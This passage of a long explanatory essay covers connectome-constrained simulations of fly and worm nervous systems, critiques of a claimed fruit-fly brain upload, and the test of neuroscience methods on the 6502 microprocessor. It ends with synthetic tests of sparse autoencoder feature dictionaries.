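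Grooming was a more independent test than feeding, because the team had used the feeding circuit to set the strength of the model's synapses. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect to aBN1, a neuron that triggers cleaning of the antennae. One group makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other makes 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses activated aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result, although a reader of the wiring diagram would expect both groups to activate it.

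The group with 78 synapses may fail to activate aBN1 because it also connects to three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the group could activate aBN1. They had not yet tried this in flies, but the proposed mechanism identifies the neurons involved and the role of each, and nobody could have found it by ranking aBN1's inputs by synapse count.

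Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions in all, and 91% agreed with experiments. Outside the screen of 106 cell types, 84% of the predictions agreed.

Some of the model's failures suggest what it leaves out. In the fly, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding even though it is probably inhibitory. The researchers suspect that it silences another inhibitory cell, which would otherwise hold back a neuron that drives MN9. The model can't reproduce this because the cell that Phantom should silence is already silent in the simulation. The model was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea. Blocking a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, had the same effect on feeding as silencing those cells. Usnea may therefore depend on signals that the wiring diagram doesn't include.

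The model was more sensitive to errors about whether a synapse excites or inhibits than to errors about its strength. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 85% or 88%. When the researchers assumed that glutamate excites neurons rather than inhibits them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

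The fly model probably did better than the worm simulation partly because it was tested on easier questions, as were the earlier predictions from fly wiring. In most tests, it had to predict only whether a neuron would fire or a proboscis would move. Shiu and colleagues doubt that their model's firing rates are accurate, and they expect it to do badly on circuits that rely heavily on signals outside synapses.

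### Filling in the unknown values by training

A single strength for every synapse is a crude assumption. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the strengths vary and found them by training the model on a task. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a response time, and each pair of connected types had its own strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

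The team then trained the model as engineers train artificial networks. They showed it video clips and adjusted the 734 values so that a small additional network could use the activity of the model's neurons to work out how each part of the picture was moving. The additional network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies, so those recordings could be used to test the model.

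Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared the results with 26 published studies. Experiments had established whether 32 types of fly neuron tend to respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the median prediction across the 50 versions was right for all 32. The best-performing versions also predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion.

The 50 versions had the same wiring and had learned the same task, but they did not all work the same way. The neuron subtype T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in some versions, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the versions that matched real flies, 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion and 5.357 for those with no preference. Versions with the right mechanism therefore performed better on average, but only by about 1%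 at most.

The disagreement about direction came from Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4. In the versions where T4c preferred downward motion, their preferences for brighter or dimmer light were the wrong way round. A researcher could therefore record from T4c alone, discard the wrong versions, and also learn how Mi4 and Mi9 respond to light.

The team also removed parts of the model's information to see how its predictions changed. With the full wiring but random values for the unknowns, the model still predicted preferences for brighter or dimmer light well, but predicted preferences for direction of motion badly. Knowing only which types connect to which, without the connections between individual cells, was not enough even with training. The list of types was still useful because the researchers used it to decide which neurons could share values. When they merged the types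 into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed, the predictions became as poor as those with random values.

### When a few recordings are enough

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of artificial networks to study how many recordings it takes to rule out the wrong versions of a whole-circuit model. One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

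With only a small number of recorded neurons, the student could predict the others well above chance. Students without the wiring could learn to match the recorded neurons but failed to predict the rest. The results held in networks built from two fly connectomes, one of a larva's movement circuit and one of the adult circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

The number of recordings required depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that make up the activity. If a thousand neurons each follow some mixture of three patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons is enough to measure the strength of each pattern, and the wiring constrains how the other neurons mix them. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons to record first.

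This is encouraging for large brains, where nobody can record everything, but it depends on the student model having the right kind of equation and lacking only the parameter values. That may not hold for a real brain. Some neurons in the worm communicate by neuropeptides, and a student model that includes only synapses may need false parameter values to match the recordings.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that simulations built from wiring also work better when connections are sparse, as they are in real brains. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then rebuilt each network from its wiring, without the strengths of its connections, and trained the copy on the same task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, activity in the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 with activity in the original. With 80% of them, the correlation was 0.38, because more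 strengths were unknown and the copy had more ways to do the task. Rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked around a sandy arena looking for banana, stopping to groom itself, while dots representing its brain flickered alongside. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* was among the early reports.

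The announcement, preserved in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, reported 95% accuracy for the underlying brain model in predicting motor behaviour, and Futurism repeated the figure. Shiu and colleagues' paper on that model reports 91% accuracy overall. The higher figure may come from the screen of 106 cell types, where the model got 101 (95%) right.

Neuroscientists asked what was moving the fly's body, since the model seemed to have no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon Systems then published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), on 10 March. The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turned events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, ran the brain model, read the activity of a few output neurons and moved the body. Two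 of the output neurons controlled steering, and another type set the forward speed. Others triggered grooming, and MN9 triggered feeding.

The movements came from separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how much a given output neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. They had also connected Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system, but called its activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. They compared their approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. They cautioned that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

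*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from later in March, accepts that this account was candid but objects that far more people saw the headline. It points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into steps, and that Eon's model had none of them. Anyone could replace the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward, and get much the same video.

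*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, makes a related criticism. A simulated body already able to walk can turn a badly timed signal from the brain model into a normal step, which hides the model's mistakes. The foundation argues that people should judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches that of a living fly.

These criticisms don't count against the brain model, which had already passed tests on feeding and grooming without a body. The model may have been choosing sensibly between feeding and grooming in the video, but the video could not show this. The walking, the most lifelike part of the performance, depended least on the connectome. Eon's account lists the nerve cord as a useful addition. The male fly's wiring diagram includes the cord, as does the one in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord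 connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026).

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had begun a project in December 2025 that turned out to be a good reply to Eon's announcement. About two weeks after the announcement, Brunton's group posted a preprint on a model with a worm's connectome and a fly's body. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) appeared with reviews in the journal eLife in August 2026.

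The worm half had all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. As in the fly model, the number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's neurotransmitter set its sign. The fly half was a physics simulation with 42 motors for the six legs and 148 sensors, which measured the angles of the legs and body and how fast they were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed the sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of whether a neuron normally sensed touch or smell.

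An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this network and left the worm's synapses unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the joint movements matched those of real walking flies.

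The sphinx walked with highly realistic joint angles and leg coordination, and its worm neurons showed regular, rhythmic activity that might have impressed someone who didn't know where they came from. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

They conclude that realistic behaviour is possible without realistic biology, and the sphinx demonstrates this. Its design differs from Eon's, but accounts disagree on how much. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, whereas Eon says it chose connections by hand and adapted controllers from earlier work. Either way, both models had a trained component between the connectome and the legs, so the warning still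 applies. Philip Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

Brunton and colleagues also argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, since all the learning took place in the trained network. This is plausible, but the version that eLife reviewed does not test it. One reviewer asked the team to do so by shuffling the connectome or replacing it with a random network or another simple system. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim "solid" but wanted more extensive analyses.

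Two other reviewers questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so training may have repurposed a real rhythm-making circuit from the worm. If so, the worm's connectome might fail at a task such as navigating by sight. Even then, walking wouldn't validate the wiring, since the wiring would still be a worm's. But these objections do limit the result, because one success at walking doesn't show that any network can produce any behaviour.

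### Controls that would test the wiring

One of those reviewers also asked how the team could have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors properly, the virtual fly would presumably have walked just as well, and many people would have taken this as a success for the connectome. The walking would have been weak evidence, because a trained network can make a virtual fly walk without any connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained to mimic real flies.

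Researchers can test directly what the wiring contributes by changing it and retraining the model. They could shuffle the connections, use another animal's connectome, or leave the connectome out and send the sensor readings straight to the trained network. Each alternative needs as much training as the original. Otherwise, it might fail only because the trained part had adapted to different wiring. If the fly walks equally well every time, researchers can't learn anything about the connectome from its walking. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist outside the team, told The Transmitter that the sphinx points to an important control of this kind. Feature dictionaries need random comparisons for much the same reason.

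A drop in performance is harder to interpret. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled model almost never activated MN9, which shows that the result depended on the fly's wiring. But random changes could easily break the few routes from taste neurons to one motor neuron, so the test doesn't show that the model's details are right. A stricter test would preserve general properties, such as how many connections each neuron has, and shuffle only which neurons are connected to each other.

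The most demanding control is to predict the effects of interventions that played no part in building the model. Shiu and colleagues did this for the response to water by silencing cell types in living flies. Five of the six types that the model needed to activate MN9 were also necessary in flies, and four of the five that it didn't need were unnecessary. A model that produced the right behaviour by the wrong route would be unlikely to get 9 out of 11 predictions right. The sphinx can't be tested this way, because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

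The same approach can show which biological details are worth adding to a model. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard artificial networks with versions that have more realistic neurons and connections, after fitting both to recorded activity. Some of the realistic details improved predictions of how the circuit would respond when researchers disturbed it, both in simulated data and in mice.

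## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Nobody fully understands how a fly's brain works, so when a method gives a wrong account of it, researchers may never find out. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, describes a vicious circle in which neuroscientists can't judge their methods of analysis without the right data, or judge the data without methods they trust. He and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, tried to get around this by using the methods on a machine that people had designed and already understood.

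### A biologist and a broken radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) inspired the microprocessor study. In the essay, Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, wondered why biologists seemed to understand a process less well the more facts they gathered about it. He remembered a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose an old broken radio with about a hundred components.

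In the essay, biologists who know only that a radio should play music buy a large supply of identical working ones. They open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see what damage stops the music. One laboratory finds that a long extendable metal object is essential and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios work without it but need a graphite object, which it names the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The two components are aerials for different wavebands, as an engineer would probably have recognised.

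Lazebnik then supposes that the biologists have catalogued every part, described every connection and recorded what happens when each part is missing. He asks whether they could now repair the broken radio. They could if one part were visibly burnt, because they could replace it with one that looked right. They probably couldn't if several adjustable parts had the wrong settings, because a setting doesn't affect how a part looks or what it connects to. Similarly, all 20 million simulated crab circuits shared one wiring diagram, and most of them failed.

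Lazebnik thought engineers do better than biologists because they have a better language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the quantities that matter, such as how much charge a capacitor holds, while leaving out details like the capacitor's colour. An engineer can therefore spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because he didn't have its diagram.

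Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retold the story with neuroscientists who measure a computer's voltages, photograph its heat and examine a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. From the machines that no longer display video, they learn that the video card is necessary for video. Their findings are correct, but none of them can explain how the computer works. Lazebnik's and Brown's stories are thought experiments, so a sceptic could reply that real scientists would do better.

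### What there is to understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run games. In it, Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and could interfere with any transistor.

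A transistor in this chip is a switch. The voltage at one of its three terminals determines whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Several gates make an adder for single binary digits, and a row of these adders can add bytes, which have eight digits. The adders are part of the arithmetic logic unit, or ALU. Small stores called registers hold the bytes the chip is working on.

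The chip uses these parts in a repeating cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits, the ALU does the addition, and the chip stores the result and reads the next instruction. The game *Donkey Kong* is a long list of such instructions, and the same circuits also run *Space Invaders*.

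Engineering students routinely learn how a microprocessor works, so Jonas and Kording knew what a successful method should reveal. It might show, for instance, that the chip contains adders or that instructions pass through a decoder. The chip should also have been easier to explain than a brain, because it has no randomness, far fewer parts and a clearer layout.

The study used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for play and had no working controls, so the chip only started each game.

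### Types in the wiring

Jonas and Kording had earlier developed a program that groups units by their connections, much as Matsliah and colleagues grouped the neurons of the fly's optic lobe. They ran it on the part of the chip around three registers, and it found several types of transistor arranged in clear spatial patterns. One type held digital states in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly acted as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

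The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so these groups differ only in how their members are connected, though a neuroscientist might take them for cell types. The groups are still informative, because a transistor's connections affect its job. But the program only sorts the transistors, and only someone who knows about inverters and registers could see what each group is for. A reader without that knowledge would not learn from the list of types that the chip executes instructions.

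The simulation could not have been built without the wiring diagram. The diagram was enough only because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and nobody knows this for every neuron in a brain. Making the diagram also required engineering knowledge, because the microscope images lacked one layer of the chip and the Visual6502 group had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the layout of the rest.

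### Disabling one transistor at a time

Next, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still reached its first picture. They reported that 1,565 transistors made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The reported figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

If these transistors were neurons, a researcher might conclude that they were specialized for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors perform simple operations that any program can use.

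An adder with a broken wire shows how a general-purpose part can seem to belong to one program. A one-bit adder takes two binary digits, A and B, and produces a sum digit and a carry digit. The sum digit counts ones and the carry digit counts twos:

total = 2 × carry + sum

Suppose a fault leaves the carry line stuck at 1:

| A | B | Normal carry, sum | Normal total | Faulty carry, sum | Faulty total |
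|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0 | 2 |

One program makes a light flash. It stores a digit, adds 1 to it at every step and keeps only the sum, so the digit alternates between 0 and 1. The program ignores the carry, so it runs perfectly on the faulty adder.

Another program starts a game once both players have pressed their buttons. It sets A to 1 when one player presses and B to 1 when the other does, and starts the game if the carry is 1. On the faulty adder the carry is always 1, so the game starts before either player has pressed a button.

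A researcher who tested these two programs would find that the fault breaks the two-player game but does not affect the flashing light. The result would repeat every time, but it would be wrong to call the wire "the two-player line". The wire indicates whether A and B are both 1, whatever the program uses that for. It looks specific to one program only because of which programs the researcher chose to test.

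Which programs fail also depends on the kind of damage. If the carry line were stuck at 0, the adder would get only 1 + 1 wrong. A program that only added 1 and 1 would therefore work with the carry line stuck at 1 but fail with it stuck at 0. Jonas and Kording forced transistors on, so forcing them off might have given a different list of "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

Faults in the real chip could be selective for similar reasons. According to *Notes on the Intel 8086 processor's arithmetic-logic unit* (2026), the 6502 has separate circuits for addition and for each logical operation. A fault in one of these circuits could leave a program unaffected if it used only the others.

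The same fault becomes informative if the researcher controls the adder's inputs. Across the four rows of the table, the faulty total is too high by 2, 2, 2 and 0. These errors show the line's causal role, which is to add 2 to the total only when both inputs are 1. Jonas and Kording similarly say that disabling transistors would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

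### What the recordings suggested

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew that none of their five examples was directly involved in setting it. They suspect the tuning appears because the chip's activity and the display both change from one stage of a game to the next. Labels on language-model features could mislead in the same way, since they are usually based on the inputs present when a feature is active.

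The team also looked for coordinated activity among 64 transistors while the chip ran *Space Invaders*. The transistors appeared to be coordinated as a group, even though most pairs were barely correlated and so seemed independent. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any coordination, the number of transistors active at once had a very different distribution.

In the working one-bit adder, each pair of digits looks independent even though the three digits together are not. If A and B are random, then A, B and the sum digit have four equally likely states: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the digits are both 1 in a quarter of cases, as two independent digits would be. Three independent digits would all be 1 in an eighth of cases, but these three never are. Someone who examined only pairs would find no relationship, even though any two of the digits determine the third.

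Electrodes and brain scanners often record the combined activity of many neurons, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within different areas of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals. Each area had its own rhythms, and the strength of the activity at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Some neuroscientists take this pattern as a sign that the brain organises itself to stay at the boundary between order and disorder. On the chip, the rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the circuit.

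A method called Granger causality did somewhat better. It tests whether one signal, X, helps predict another, Y, by comparing two equations:

Yₜ ≈ a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + …

Yₜ ≈ a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + …

The first equation predicts Y from its own past values, and the second adds the past values of X. If the second predicts Y better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded areas, which may influence both signals.

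The method correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who didn't already know the chip's design could not have told the correct findings from the mistakes.

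Finally, Jonas and Kording looked for a few patterns that could summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activity of transistor i at time t as

xᵢ(t) ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ hₖ(t)

Here hₖ(t) is the strength of pattern k at time t, and wᵢₖ is how much transistor i takes part in it. None of these numbers can be negative. A sparse autoencoder also rewrites activity as a sum of learned patterns, but it may have millions of them. Jonas and Kording used six, which they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

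They then compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, a second followed the clock in opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

This was probably the most successful analysis, since these signals are real and the chip needs them. But the clock only synchronizes the circuits, and the read-write signal doesn't reveal what the chip does with the data. The matches also depended on having a list of known signals. Six patterns and 25 signals gave 150 possible matches, and the paper shows the ones that were easiest to interpret. A neuroscientist who finds a pattern that follows some variable has no such list for checking what else the pattern might have matched.

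### What would have helped

Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to their results. They tested what they call the "naïve use" of standard methods, which graduate students learn in neuroinformatics courses, and they thought newer methods might reveal somewhat more if they could be scaled up enough. They also observed the chip only as it started three games, so they may have missed much of what it can do. The chip also differs from a brain in that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years.

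None of these limits undermines Jonas and Kording's main claim, that more data would not be enough. They already had all the data the simulation could produce. They blame the approaches neuroscientists were using, and rightly reject the conclusion that neuroscience can't explain computation. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the audience was split when Jonas presented the work at a workshop.

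Jonas and Kording say that theory is the most obvious thing that would have helped them. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. People who know what to look for can explain parts of the same chip. *The 6502 CPU's overflow flag explained at the silicon level* (2013) describes a photograph of the chip as "impossibly complex", then uses the Visual6502 reconstruction to explain one of the chip's circuits transistor by transistor.

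The circuit detects sums that don't fit in a byte. A byte can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a top digit of 0 for positive numbers and 1 for negative ones. Adding 100 and 100 should give 200, but the resulting byte stands for −56. The circuit checks the top digits of the two numbers and the carry from the digit below. It raises a warning if both numbers are positive and there is a carry, or if both are negative and there isn't. This explanation covers what each transistor does and why the chip needs the circuit. According to the author's comment under Hackaday's *how 6502 overflow works* (2013), existing schematics and labels on many of the transistors made the circuit fairly quick to find.

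Theory has played a similar part in the study of at least one brain circuit. Pisokas (2021), in *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, simplified the wiring that tracks which way a fly is facing. Pisokas grouped the neurons into four classes, numbered the places where they meet, drew their connections as arrows and merged neurons that did the same job. The resulting circuit was a ring of eight positions.

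Activity at one position on the ring excites its neighbours on both sides, while inhibitory neurons suppress activity elsewhere, so a single "bump" of activity forms. Some of the excitatory neurons shift the bump clockwise and others anticlockwise. If turning the body strengthens one group more than the other, the bump moves round the ring like a compass needle.

Pisokas drew on earlier work. Theorists had proposed a ring of this kind to explain cells in rats, and recordings from flies had shown the bump. Pisokas also assumed that neurons with overlapping branches connect, and used the recordings to decide which neurons to merge. The wiring showed how the fly might build a mechanism that researchers already had reason to expect.

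Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests working up from single transistors with less theory. A researcher could set one transistor's inputs and measure its output, then do the same for small groups until they recognised gates, and then for adders. With the wiring diagram, they might build the kind of explanation that engineers use.

Knowing where each module begins and ends would save a lot of work. A circuit that adds two bytes and an incoming carry has 17 binary inputs, so testing every combination takes 131,072 tests (2¹⁷). If the researcher knows that the circuit consists of eight one-bit adders with three inputs each, and knows how they are wired together, 64 tests (8 × 2³) are enough to check the adders. Benster points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it can be divided into a hierarchy like a chip's.

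### Is the chip a fair comparison?

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that the 6502 chip is a misleading stand-in for a brain because *Donkey Kong* had no influence on the design of its transistors. Engineers design each layer of a computer to work without depending on the details of the others, which lets the same program run on different hardware, for example. So there was little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game.

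Brains and neural networks don't have this separation. Learning makes many small changes to their parts, guided by how well the whole system performs, and the essay suggests that this ties the parts more closely to the outside world. Its examples are neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston and memories that researchers can selectively erase in animals. In language models, researchers have found interpretable features and changed the models' behaviour by adjusting those features.

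The objection is persuasive when applied to measuring tuning and disabling single parts. A "*Donkey Kong* transistor" was unlikely, but a language model trained on text about the Golden Gate Bridge would plausibly develop a feature for it. Methods that revealed nothing useful about the chip may therefore work better on a learned system.

But a closer tie to the world doesn't show what a unit does with the information. The transistors tuned to brightness were misleading because two things changed together, which can happen in any system. Learned systems also have general-purpose parts. In the essay's own example, language models can detect that one word followed another earlier in a text and predict that it will do so again, even with words absent from their training data. A researcher who disabled the parts responsible while testing only a few kinds of text might think those parts served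 only one kind, as with the carry line.

The essay's author accepts much of this, and thinks neuroscientists can find and sometimes steer variables inside brains and language models but can't yet explain either system as precisely as people can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

### Measuring every neuron's inputs and outputs

Kording later co-wrote *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a more ambitious experiment on a real nervous system. Researchers would measure how the output of every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* depends on its inputs, including chemical signals sent outside synapses. They would then combine these input-output functions into a simulation, connect it to a simulated body and test whether it responded to new conditions as a real worm does.

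They estimate that one experimental setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year. Each worm would have light-sensitive proteins in a random few of its neurons, so they could activate many different combinations across the worms. They calculated, with considerable uncertainty, that they would need the equivalent of about 250 days of continuous recording from the whole nervous system.

The combinations matter because one neuron's effect may depend on what others are doing. In the one-bit adder, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the sum digit if B is 0 and lowers it if B is 1. If B is equally often 0 and 1, A's average effect on the sum digit is zero, even though changing A always changes the digit. Haspel and colleagues make a related criticism of existing measurements of signals between the worm's neurons, which give average effects and miss such interactions.

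If the proposal succeeds, it would show that input-output functions are enough to simulate a nervous system. The simulation would be a great advance on the worm simulations built from synapse counts, and researchers could use it to test theories easily. But they would then have what Jonas and Kording started with, an accurate simulation of a system and no explanation of it. Haspel and colleagues call prediction "only the first step" and hope that experiments on the simulation would then connect neural activity to concepts such as memory and decision-making.

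### Recovering a design from its wiring

Kording also returned to the 6502 with a better method. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) tried to infer from recordings alone which transistors influence which. To find the actual influences, they changed transistors one at a time in the simulator and noted which others responded within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of *Donkey Kong*, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed an influence.

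They trained a neural network on pairs of recordings from one half of the chip, labelled with the right answers, and tested it on the other half. They scored methods by average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every true influence above every false one, and about 0.01 for random guessing because true influences are so rare. The network scored 0.48 and Granger causality scored 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games without further training.

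The improvement is large, but it would be hard to repeat in a brain because the network learned from thousands of interventions on the same chip. Its output also doesn't explain how the chip works. For example, one transistor affected many others at one moment and hardly any at another. Wang and Kording traced its wide influence to a connection with the clock. A transistor can matter to the chip in this way without being the part that adds or compares numbers.

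Engineers who study other people's chips have developed quite different methods. They need to find faults, check for hidden malicious circuits or replace chips that nobody makes any more, and they often have only a netlist, a list of gates and connections. According to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, they divide the netlist into groups, identify what each group does, reconstruct the algorithm and then work out what it is for.

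Many of the engineers' methods depend on knowing how people design chips. The digits of a number usually go through the same operations, for example, so gates with similar surroundings probably handle digits of the same number. Circuits that control a sequence of steps usually contain loops, because the next step depends on the current one. They also compare groups of gates with libraries of known circuits, and can then prove mathematically that a match is exact. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) describes a neural network that could correctly identify the kind of circuit, such as an adder or a multiplier, that more than 80% of gates belonged to.

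AI agents can now do much more of this work. In *RTLREX* (2026), a language model used specialised tools to recover a higher-level description of each of the 30 circuits in a benchmark, in terms of numbers, registers and operations instead of single gates. Independent checks established that each description was equivalent to the original circuit. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent took less than ten minutes to turn the physical layout of a modern chip component into a model that matched the component's behaviour at every clock cycle.

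A chip's wiring can therefore be enough to recover much of its design, so missing information does not explain why the neuroscience methods failed. The engineered layers that make a chip a poor stand-in for a brain also make it easier to explain, because they provide standard modules that an engineer or a language model can recognise.

Even so, an exact model may explain nothing. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a copy of the original gates would pass any equivalence test, so the paper also requires the recovered description to be much more compact than the netlist. By this standard, the agents succeeded in 17 of 21 combinations of language model and circuit, compared with 6 when the language model received the whole netlist at once.

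The final step, working out what a recovered algorithm is for, has had much less attention. Karadağ and colleagues found only proposals for experts to do it by hand. They also found that almost all the methods assume an error-free netlist, and they could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers. Neuroscientists would face greater difficulties because their wiring diagrams contain errors and they have no library of standard brain circuits. Researchers studying a language model have its exact weights, so they can check a proposed explanation against the network itself, but they also lack a library of the modules they should expect to find.

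## Feature dictionaries tested where the answer is known

Jonas and Kording could tell that standard neuroscience methods had failed on the microprocessor because they already knew how the chip worked. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the model's activity and how well its entries fit their labels. A dictionary could do well on both counts and still list the wrong features. To test for this, researchers can create artificial activity from features they chose, train a dictionary on it, and check whether the dictionary contains those features.

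### Hiding 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. To make each activation vector, they picked about 20 features at random, gave each a strength near 1 and added them up. The data therefore fitted the theory behind sparse autoencoders exactly. The dictionaries also had the right settings, with 3,200 entries and about 20 active at a time.

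The team tested four designs. TopK keeps the 20 strongest entries for every vector. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of vectors, so some get more than 20 entries and others fewer. JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold, learned in training. Matryoshka also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the vectors by themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues scored each dictionary on explained variance and on how well it recovered the true features. Explained variance is the same measure as the R² that Randi and colleagues calculated for their worm simulation, so it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Recovery of a true feature is the highest cosine similarity between that feature and any dictionary entry.

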